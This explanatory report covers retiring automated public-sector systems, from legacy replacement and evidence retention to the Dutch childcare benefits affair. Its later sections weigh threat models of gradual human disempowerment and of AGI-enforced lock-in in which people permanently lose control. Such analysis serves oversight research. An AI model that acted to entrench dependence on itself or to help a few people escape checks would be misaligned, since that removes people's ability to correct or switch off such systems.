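When two systems run side by side, only one should be able to act, or the agency may pay people twice. Suppose both process the same 10,000 cases a month and disagree on 2% of them. If staff need half an hour to review each of the 200 disagreements, the comparison takes 100 hours a month. The systems may also agree and both be wrong, for example because they apply the same outdated legal rule, so staff also need test cases with legally correct answers.

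Running the old and new systems together can become permanent. If the old system costs £5 million a year and the new one £4 million, each year of overlap costs £4 million more than running only the old one. Once the old system closes, the operator saves £1 million a year compared with before the replacement, so it takes four years to recover the cost of one year's overlap. The operator should set one date for the old system to stop accepting new cases and another for it to close.

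### Old systems that outlast their replacements

Government auditors have found many systems still in use despite plans to replace them. In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, identified the ten critical federal systems most in need of modernisation. They were about 8 to 51 years old and together cost about $337 million a year to run. Three of the ten agencies had no documented modernisation plan. Only two had plans that covered the milestones, the work required and what would happen to the old system.

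Having a plan may not be enough to get an old system retired. The Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, aimed to replace the Individual Master File, a system about 60 years old that holds taxpayers' accounts, by 2030. In January 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that the service had suspended two projects essential to the replacement to work on other priorities, and no longer knew when it would finish. In 2025, GAO named 11 critical systems that needed modernising, eight of which used outdated programming languages.

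The UK's National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that government departments had at least 228 legacy systems, and that about half lacked a fully funded plan to deal with their risks. These audits focus on problem systems, so they cannot show how often replacements fail. Old age is a poor reason to retire software that works well. But an agency that has postponed a replacement for years will probably find it harder to remove the old system quickly if a court declares it unlawful.

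### What the NIST framework asks for

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) calls for procedures to phase out AI systems safely, without increasing risk or making the organisation less trustworthy (Govern 1.7). The accompanying playbook, NIST's *Govern*, warns against deleting systems indiscriminately, because regulators or investigators may need them later. It suggests a policy that covers users' concerns, continuity of service, connected systems, data retention and migration to a replacement. It also suggests specifying where and for how long to store retired models and whatever is needed to understand or run them.

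Manage 2.4 covers bypassing, disengaging or deactivating a system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use. It asks organisations to have the means to do this and to assign responsibility for it. According to NIST's *Manage*, deactivation may be necessary when:

- the system reaches the end of its life;
- its risks exceed what the organisation tolerates;
- the organisation cannot fix it;
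- the available fixes would not meet legal or other standards;
- monitoring reveals an approaching danger that nobody can fix in time.

It recommends setting thresholds in advance, reviewing backup plans regularly, preserving material for legal review and finding the root cause before redeploying anything.

The suggested actions for these two provisions do not include compensating people or reopening past decisions. An organisation could take every suggested action and still leave thousands of wrong debts in place. NIST is updating the framework and will revise the playbook afterwards.

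### Keeping evidence and deleting data

An operator often has good reasons both to delete a retired system and to keep it. The Australian standard's *Statement 41* tells agencies to preserve compliance records for future audits, but also to wipe servers and ensure that no data remains in the cloud. Agencies can do both by copying the records first. An addendum on AI agents, *Decommission*, tells agencies to properly remove or repurpose each agent's logs. If an agency removed the logs before copying them, it would lose its evidence of what the agent did.

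Deletion protects people from leaks, and nobody can sell a deleted model or switch it back on. People whom a system wrongly labelled as fraudsters also have good reason to want the label deleted. In a 2023 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms developed from them.

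But people who want to appeal or claim compensation may need the evidence for years. In March 2026, officials were still reporting to parliament on giving parents in the Dutch childcare benefits affair their files, according to Officiële bekendmakingen's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). The GDPR allows for such long retention by exempting data needed for legal claims from the right to erasure.

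A reasonable compromise is to delete the data from all working systems and keep one sealed copy offline. The copy should contain the program, the version of the rules, the inputs and the decisions, so an expert can reconstruct any case. Someone outside the team that ran the system should control access and log each use. The operator should delete the copy on a fixed date after the last appeal deadline, unless cases are still pending. Before then, it should warn affected people so they can request their files. If the model is dangerous, for example because others could misuse it, the operator may have to keep only the inputs and decisions and accept that nobody can rerun the cases.

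### Access and scheduled jobs

Retired software can still do damage if it stays connected, as Knight Capital's unused Power Peg function did. After making the sealed copy, the operator should revoke the system's logins, its keys to other databases and its authority to instruct the bank. The operator also has to cancel scheduled jobs, including those that other organisations run on their own computers.

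It is safer to disable an account for a few weeks before deleting it, because staff can restore it if an overlooked service fails. During those weeks, staff should count the system's letters, payments and database entries every day, as they do after a pause.

### Correcting the records it wrote

Britain's 2020 exam grades show how a system can influence records after it is withdrawn. Ehsan, Singh and colleagues (2022) interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers for *The Algorithmic Imprint* in Bangladesh, where many students take British A-level exams. Teachers had to estimate each student's grade and rank the students in every subject without ties, because the standardisation algorithm could not process ties. After worldwide protests, the exam boards dropped the algorithm and reverted to the teachers' estimates. But nobody regraded the students, and every teacher interviewed said they would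 have graded differently without the compulsory ranking.

The interviews took place about a year or more after the events, and the researchers had prompted the teachers to think about the algorithm's lasting effects. The interviews are therefore weak evidence of how much the grades would have changed. Still, they point to an easily overlooked problem. The data an operator falls back on might have been different if staff had never prepared it for the system.

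To correct its records, the operator needs to find every field that the system wrote and every field that staff filled in for the system to use. Staff should recalculate these from the original evidence, or leave them blank if the evidence is missing. They also have to notify everyone who received a copy, as they would after a successful appeal.

Past decisions that relied on those records need reopening too. This occasionally happens. In Idaho, after an algorithm cut people's home care, a legal settlement guaranteed that they would keep their original budgets.

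### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and may have to repay some of it once their actual costs and income are known. The tax office used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and staff checked the riskiest ones by hand. Frimpong dates the model's use to 2013–2019.

Frimpong writes that the model treated dual nationality as a risk factor. The Dutch data protection authority's findings differ slightly. It found that the model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality, and that the tax office had separately kept dual nationality records it should have deleted. The tax office stopped using nationality in the model in October 2018. In 2021, the authority fined the tax office €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory processing.

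The model helped determine whom officials checked, but most of the damage came after the checks. Until October 2019, officials and the highest administrative court interpreted the law as all or nothing, so a parent who could not prove a small part of the costs could lose the whole benefit. Suppose a parent had childcare costs of €12,000, received €10,000 in benefit and could prove payment of only €11,500. Under the strict interpretation, she would have had to repay the full €10,000. A proportionate reduction would have been about €417.

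Officials did further harm by their own choices, as the table shows.

| What happened to parents | Main cause | Would removing the model have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants without Dutch nationality faced extra checks | The model | Yes, where the model had selected them |
| Parents had to repay a full year's benefit over a small shortfall | The law, as officials and courts interpreted it | No |
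| Hundreds of parents lost payments because officials suspected their childminding agency | Officials | No |
| Parents whom officials labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence could not get an affordable payment plan | Officials and their policies | No |

These causes reinforced one another, because a discriminatory check was far more damaging when a small mistake could lead to a debt of €10,000. But retiring only the model would have left most of the harmful procedure in place. Parliament's inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the affair had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned a month later.

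### A flat sum or individual damages

A flat sum reaches people quickly and spares them from proving every loss, but it gives the same amount to people with very different losses. Individual assessment can match the payment to the loss, but it is slow and requires evidence that people may no longer have. The Dutch government combined the two by giving each recognised victim €30,000, and more if an assessment supported it.

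By the end of 2025, officials had assessed essentially all of the more than 69,000 applications, according to a letter published by the Dutch parliament, the Staten-Generaal. Answers published by its upper house, the Eerste Kamer (2026), report that about 60% of parents recognised as victims received exactly €30,000 and 40% received more. The overall average was about €40,400, so those who received more got about €56,000 on average. Payments totalled more than €1.7 billion, which implies roughly 42,000 recognised victims. Johnson and colleagues describe the scheme as paying €30,000 to all families that an algorithm falsely accused, but many parents received more, and the algorithm played a smaller role than this description suggests.

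Parents with larger losses can claim additional damages, but this part of the scheme is behind schedule. They can either tell a foundation called SGH what happened to them and have it work out an amount, or enter their losses on a government website. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that the website can produce an offer within a month and SGH takes three times as long, yet four in five parents choose SGH. Perhaps many choose it because they want somebody to hear their story.

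In September 2026, SGH was completing about 300 claims a month but needed to complete at least 675 a month for the government to make all its offers by the end of 2027. That target implies that about 10,000 claims were outstanding, which would take until the middle of 2029 at 300 a month. Another 286 parents applied in the two months after the March 2026 deadline, according to a letter on Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's publications site, and officials are deciding case by case whether to accept late claims.

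The flat sum may also have gone to many people who were not victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC. Seven people closely involved in the assessments estimated that 20,000 or more parents were wrongly recognised as victims, and NRC also saw internal emails and memos. If they are right, almost half of the recognised parents did not qualify, and the state paid them at least €600 million. The ministry is not asking for the money back.

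According to the same investigation, officials and ministers ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases delayed help for real victims. Making a smaller first payment after a light check, and larger ones later to people who could show that they were affected, would have reduced the money lost on each person wrongly recognized as a victim. Asking for full proof at the start would have been worse, because the tax office had ruined many parents by demanding it.

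Some harm is difficult to repair with money. Frimpong reports that youth protection services removed more than 1,600 children from affected families. Finding out how many of these removals the debts caused requires looking at each file, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that a promised reassessment of all the files was not going ahead for the time being. In a ruling published on 25 November 2026, the District Court of The Hague held the state liable for the harm suffered by one affected parent's children, who had brought the case. Members of parliament have asked the government about this ruling (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

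Lawsuits can also leave most victims without compensation. In Arkansas, a court settlement required the state to pay $460,000 to three people whose home care an algorithm had severely cut, but hundreds of others received nothing. The algorithm's supplier paid none of the settlement. A contract that makes the supplier pay for harm caused by its own errors would give it a stronger reason to prevent them.

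### Who is responsible for what remains

After a system is switched off, its project team usually moves on, and no one may be responsible for complaints any longer. Frimpong calls the effects that persist after withdrawal "AI debris" and divides them into six kinds, with a question for an auditor to ask about each. The paper's two cases, the Dutch affair and a discontinued recruitment tool at Amazon, provide very uneven evidence for the six kinds.

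| Kind of debris | Question for the auditor | Evidence from the two cases |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do people distrust the organisation even if the system never affected them? | The Dutch government's resignation |
| Accountability | Can the organisation name who is responsible for repairs today? | Slow Dutch compensation |
| Capability | Could staff do the work competently without the system? | Inference from Amazon |
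| Data | Do current records still contain the system's classifications? | None |
| Procedural | Does the workflow still assume that the system's outputs exist? | Inference from Amazon |
| Equity | Are particular people still suffering from past decisions? | Dutch families' debts, and inference from Amazon |

Amazon developed its tool between 2014 and 2017, training it on ten years of hiring decisions, most of which had favoured men. The tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". No independent auditor examined it, and Amazon published no account of what happened to its hiring afterwards. Frimpong acknowledges that any lasting influence on recruiters is therefore an inference. The Dutch case is well documented, but much of its harm came from the law and officials, so it is only partial evidence of the effects that remain after a model is retired. The six questions make a useful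 checklist, but nobody yet knows how common most of these effects are.

Frimpong also proposes a 13-step protocol, numbered 0 to 12, and lists the documents an auditor should expect at each step. The organisation first defines what triggers a withdrawal, then freezes a record of the system's outputs and decisions and documents how staff actually used it. It reviews incidents and near misses, then checks its data, workflows, staff skills and public trust. Next it keeps appeals and compensation open, names an officer responsible for the remaining risks, carries out repairs, informs the public and archives the lessons. The protocol barely covers disconnecting the software, so an operator would need to combine it with the technical steps above.

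The main difficulty with the protocol is that organisations following it would produce evidence that others could use against them. Frimpong concludes that few would adopt it voluntarily and that regulators or large customers should require it, with some protection for honest reporting, as in aviation. Such protection should cover employees who report mistakes. If it also shielded the organisation from claims, the people it had harmed would have to bear their own losses.

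### Checking months later

Staff may keep applying a retired system's rules by hand because they have learned them or the rules are still in the manual. Six months after the shutdown, someone outside the team should search forms, manuals and training material for the old thresholds and categories.

Staff decisions can also show whether an old rule is still in use. Suppose a retired system sent every claimant with more than £500 in bank deposits for investigation, and the new procedure has no such limit. If staff now investigate 80 of 1,000 claimants with deposits just below £500 but 310 of 1,000 just above it, they are almost certainly still using the limit. If the two numbers are similar, staff have probably stopped using it, although they could still be applying other old rules.

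A product can also return under another name. Johnson and colleagues report that the company behind the predictive policing software PredPol renamed itself Geolitica a month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the software. Another police technology company, SoundThinking, acquired Geolitica's intellectual property in 2023 and still maintains versions of its algorithms. Before buying a replacement, an operator should ask the supplier where the code and training data came from.

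Even an entirely new system can inherit old errors if its developers train it on the retired system's decisions. The operator can check for this by running the new system on cases the old one is known to have decided wrongly and counting how many mistakes it repeats. This check requires the sealed evidence, so the operator should keep that copy until the check is complete.

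## Whether dependence on many such systems could become permanent

Robodebt ran for more than three years, but the government that ended it still had courts, staff and other computers that worked without it. Some researchers argue that if automated systems take over enough of the economy and the state, people could permanently lose the ability to change course, even if no machine ever seeks power. No single work makes the argument in exactly this form, but its steps are:

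1. Each organisation has sensible reasons to hand more decisions to machines, and those that refuse fall behind. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call the result "erosion of control".
2. Governments and companies then need people's labour, taxes and consent less, so they have less reason to serve them. This is the central claim of Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*.
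3. The dependencies reinforce one another. Kulveit and colleagues argue that lost influence over the economy weakens influence over the state and culture, and vice versa. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a related process in which many small disruptions accumulate until one more causes a collapse.
4. At some point no affordable way back exists. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the cost of switching off to become prohibitive. Sienicki and Sienicki set a stricter condition, which is that people must permanently lack any realistic means of regaining their influence.

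These works mostly concern AI far more capable than the software behind Robodebt. An agency can become dependent on simple programs, but a government would become much less dependent on its population only if machines could do most paid work.

### Why organisations keep delegating

Hendrycks and colleagues describe small decisions to automate, each of which saves time or money. Once automated companies work faster or more cheaply, competitors need more automation to keep up. Kulveit and colleagues add that employers pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but face few comparable costs for machines. Firms and workers may also stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, so those skills can disappear before the machines are ready.

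This is the best-supported step. In the earlier examples, the five agencies that stayed on an inferior system and the official who looked only three years ahead also made choices that were reasonable given their circumstances. But competition explains less about public bodies such as HMRC, which had no rival pressing it to postpone its payroll check.

A rule that applies to everyone can also remove the disadvantage of being careful. If every lender must let a person review refusals, no lender loses business by doing so. Such a rule is harder to establish between countries. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries hold back, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least influence. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warn that a government that removed AI from its military could leave itself exposed.

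*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes the same process inside government. In its account, institutions come to see human deliberation as a slow and expensive obstacle, delegate more, and lose the capacity to deliberate, after which nobody can contest the machines' decisions. This final claim is too strong, because people with weak skills, like the pilots who had to navigate without a flight computer, may still be able to learn.

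### What happens when institutions need people less

According to Kulveit and colleagues, people influence large institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and indirectly, because the institutions cannot function without them. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and workers have received around 60% of that output for over a century. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If machines did most of the work and policing, and taxes on AI profits funded the state, a government could ignore its citizens much more easily.

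The main historical evidence comes from "rentier states", which are funded largely by income such as oil revenue rather than by taxes on their people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such governments tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that this is not inevitable. However, Norway still taxes its citizens heavily and needs them to work, so its example does not show what would happen if a state needed neither their taxes nor their work.

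Retired people are another partial counterexample. Most do little paid work, yet governments in many democracies take great care not to offend them, because they vote. A defender of the argument could reply that votes matter only as long as officials and soldiers would refuse to help a government that ignored an election. That reply seems right, and it makes automating the police and army more worrying than automating offices.

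The stable share of income going to workers is also evidence that a century of automation did not make people unnecessary. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could be different because it may also learn the new jobs that displaced workers would otherwise take. It is not yet clear whether it will, but a lasting fall in workers' share of income would be an early sign.

But people may lose influence while they still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people working alone will first have to compete with teams that combine people and AI assistants. If these teams win because they are faster, but their output reflects the assistants' values more than the people's, economically important work could drift away from what people want without any rise in unemployment, and incomes could even grow. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people remain prosperous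 but decide less and less, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs.

### Do institutions correct one another?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections through which the state could correct the economy, and the public could correct the state, can also carry harm. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to influence both laws and public attitudes. A remedy may also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose machines replace most workers, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. This makes up for the lost wages, but people now depend on the state for their income, and the state no longer depends on their taxes.

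Kasirzadeh describes a different route in a thought experiment set in 2040. Manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and the loss of nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs have each weakened society. A disturbance in one part then spreads to connected parts, as a small trading error can set off a chain of automated trades. Past a certain threshold, the whole system changes abruptly. Kasirzadeh does not estimate where that threshold lies or how likely the scenario is. Here the systems fail together, whereas in gradual disempowerment they may keep working well by most ordinary measures.

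In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that both accounts include only feedback that makes the problem worse and treat people as onlookers. In practice, people interpret what is happening, organise and fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Countries also differ in their laws and institutions, so AI will probably spread along several paths, some of which may reverse.

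The earlier cases give this critique some support. Protests forced exam boards to drop their grading algorithm in 2020, and a Dutch court ended SyRI. Both are examples of the corrective feedback that Jedlička finds missing.

But the critique is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss checks and balances and give reasons why they might fail. Resistance can also fail. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, and expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form a powerful group defending it. A government frightened by unrest might even automate its police sooner. Jedlička therefore gives good reasons to doubt that people would lose power without resisting, but much weaker reasons to think that they would keep control after a conflict.

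Differences between countries are a stronger objection to the claim that the loss would be worldwide. If one country keeps its human benefits assessors and grid engineers, they can train people elsewhere. The loss would be global only if every such country also gave up these staff or lost its independence, and falling behind economically does not always lead to either.

### What would make the loss permanent

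Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible. A simple calculation shows how much more permanence requires. Let $p_t$ be the chance that people regain control in year $t$, if they have not done so already. The chance that they never do is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-p_t).$$

If $p_t$, the annual chance of regaining control, stays at 1%, the chance that people are still without control is about 37% after 100 years and 5% after 300, and it keeps falling towards zero. If $p_t$ starts at 5% but halves every ten years, there is about a 36% chance that they never regain control, even though $p_t$ was higher at the start. Dependence therefore doesn't become permanent just because it is difficult to reverse. Something also has to keep reducing $p_t$, fast enough that its values over all future years add up to a finite total.

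Growing dependence could make such systems very hard to switch off for a while. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense cost. But the comparison also suggests a limit to their argument, because people can change a grid while it is running. Britain generated about two fifths of its electricity from coal in 2012 and closed its last coal power station in 2024 without switching off the grid. People who cannot do without a service may still be able to choose who runs it, what rules it follows and what it uses.

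*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) rates how hard it would be to reverse 15 developments that could stop governments from restraining advanced AI. It places society's dependence on AI among six that are difficult to reverse. It rates five others as almost impossible to reverse, including the public release of a catastrophically dangerous model, and four as reversible. These ratings are one researcher's judgements, and they concern limits on further AI development rather than the removal of systems already in use. Barnett recommends letting people keep using existing safe systems, because they would then give up less under restraint and accept it more easily.

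### From one system to a network

Public bodies have cancelled dozens of individual automated systems, but they relied on alternatives that still worked. When courts ruled against automated care assessments, officials could train human assessors because people still knew how to do the assessments. Irish hospitals coped without their computers in 2021 partly because staff could use mobile phones. Officials could not have trained assessors if every agency had automated the same work, and the phones would have been unavailable if they had depended on the same network as the computers.

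Suppose a country has 20 automated services, each of which needs 50 trained people to replace it temporarily, and has 200 such people in total. It can stop any four services at once. If a fault at a shared supplier stops all 20, the country needs 1,000 people but has only 200.

The government could still replace the whole network in stages. If replacing a service takes six months and staff can work on four at a time, replacing all 20 takes two and a half years. This works only if operators do not create new dependencies faster than staff remove old ones. Staff would replace eight services a year, so a government that allowed ten new dependent services a year would fall further behind even if every replacement succeeded.

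Some networks also have to restart in a particular order. Most power stations need outside electricity to start, so engineers keep a few that can start without it after a blackout. Administrative systems can depend on each other too. If the payment system checks identities against a register, and the register's staff can log in only through the payment system's accounts, neither can restart first. Officials who test each system separately might not discover this.

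Successful reversals of single systems are reasonable evidence that people could gradually dismantle a network of them, if its parts can be separated and someone keeps the necessary skills, but they are poor evidence that people could stop the network suddenly.

### If AI spreads slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology". They expect it to transform the economy and society over decades, according to *Lab vs. Life*, a discussion of their work. They point to earlier technologies, which organisations adopted slowly and unevenly, and reject the idea that technology determines its own future. On this view, governments would have time to notice dependence and respond.

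The view of AI as normal technology is mainly a claim about how quickly organisations put new abilities to use, so rapid progress in AI does not by itself refute it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* objects to readers who adopted the view because one new model had disappointed them. Dropping it because a later model was impressive would be equally hasty.

Critics dispute the comparison with earlier technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that they are not understating AI's impact. Companies can copy a trained model much faster than they can build railways or train workers, so earlier technologies may be a poor guide to how quickly AI will be adopted.

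Even slow adoption can produce lasting dependence. Auditors found that some of the US government's most critical computer systems were decades old, although agencies had had plenty of time to replace them. Slow change gives institutions more opportunities to act, but it also makes each year's change easier to ignore. In response to the hope that institutions will adapt, Sienicki and Sienicki argue that institutions can improve and still fall behind what they are meant to control.

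### Nobody steers, or a few people do

If most people lost control, one possible outcome is that nobody would have it. Automated companies would supply one another and automated agencies would regulate them, but no person would have chosen the combined result. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this can happen even if every system follows its operator's instructions, so making individual systems obedient would not prevent it.

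A few people could also hold power through obedient systems. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) explains how such control could last if it relied on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do. Dictatorships have ended because rulers died, successors wanted something else, officials disobeyed, or rebels and foreign powers overthrew them. An institution run by AGI could store its goals digitally, correct copying errors, have many copies of the AGI check one another, and manage without human officials. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer if no outside rival could defeat it.

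They argue that this would be technically feasible, not that it is likely or that the goals would be bad. They also assume that someone can make AGI pursue fixed goals reliably and that one institution, or an alliance, becomes dominant. If those assumptions hold, they give a clearer reason for permanence than dependence alone. When nobody directs the systems, people may find recovery difficult, but no one is necessarily trying to stop them. Rulers with obedient machines could deliberately keep reducing $p_t$ by finding and suppressing every attempt at recovery.

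Obedience protects the operator from a system that does the wrong thing, but other people are still at risk if the operator orders the wrong thing. Suppose a minister wants to cut off the benefits of people in towns that voted for the opposition. If 100 officials have to take part, and each independently has a 2% chance of refusing or telling a journalist, the chance that they all comply and stay quiet is only about 13%. If the minister can give the same order to software, nobody in the agency may have to take part, and the plan would work better if the software were more reliable.

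Human officials are an imperfect safeguard, and their choices are rarely independent. Dutch officials labelled parents as fraudsters for years, and Australian officials raised unlawful debts. But some people inside an organisation can object or leave with evidence, and an operator that replaces them all with automated systems removes that check. Designers could partly restore it with limits that the operator cannot change alone, such as requiring a separate legal office to approve any new ground for stopping payments.

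A national office with the power to switch off any automated system would help if nobody controlled these systems, but it could also make it easier for one group to take control. Whoever captured the office could threaten every bank, hospital and newspaper that relied on automated systems. Dividing the power between courts, regulators and the legislature makes capture harder but can delay an urgent stop. Letting each of several bodies order a temporary stop, but requiring a court to approve a long one, would reduce both problems.

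### What governments could measure

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, and the complexity of legislation. Legislative complexity is a weak indicator, because laws can become more complicated without AI. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, even in military systems alone. The paper suggests that researchers might eventually detect it by following the same measures over time.

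Governments can already measure some of what makes a way back possible:

| Measure | How to obtain it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Tested time without the system | Run a drill and record how long staff and backups can provide the minimum service | It is shorter than the time needed to install a replacement |
| Share of decisions with a working appeal | Sample decisions at random and check whether each affected person could have had a wrong one reversed in time | The share falls while the number of automated decisions rises |
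| Number of essential functions sharing one supplier | Trace each function to its software, data centre and any AI model it uses | One failure would stop more functions than the fallback can cover |

If a payment agency can manage for 10 days without its system but needs 90 to install another, it has an 80-day gap. It can narrow the gap by strengthening its fallback or by preparing a replacement in advance.

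Suppose auditors sample 1,000 decisions to check whether people can appeal them. They find that 900 people were told of the decision, 600 of those received usable reasons, and 240 of those could reach someone able to reverse it within a month. Then 24% had a working appeal, even if the agency has a written appeal procedure for all 1,000.

The supplier count has to include indirect suppliers. If a government buys 12 essential functions from six companies, but nine of those functions run in the same data centre, one fire could stop all nine.

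Nobody knows what values of these measures would mark a point of no return. Barnett warns that governments may recognise it only after passing it, and therefore recommends acting early. The trend over several years is likely to be more informative than any single figure. Drills and audits are cheap enough to start before anyone agrees on a threshold.

These three measures would not reveal control by a few people, who could maintain excellent fallbacks and let citizens appeal over small sums. An auditor should also count how many bodies can order each system stopped without the consent of the operator or the head of government. The count should include only bodies whose orders have stopped the system in a drill, since a court order achieves little if the only people who can carry it out answer to the person it is meant to restrain.
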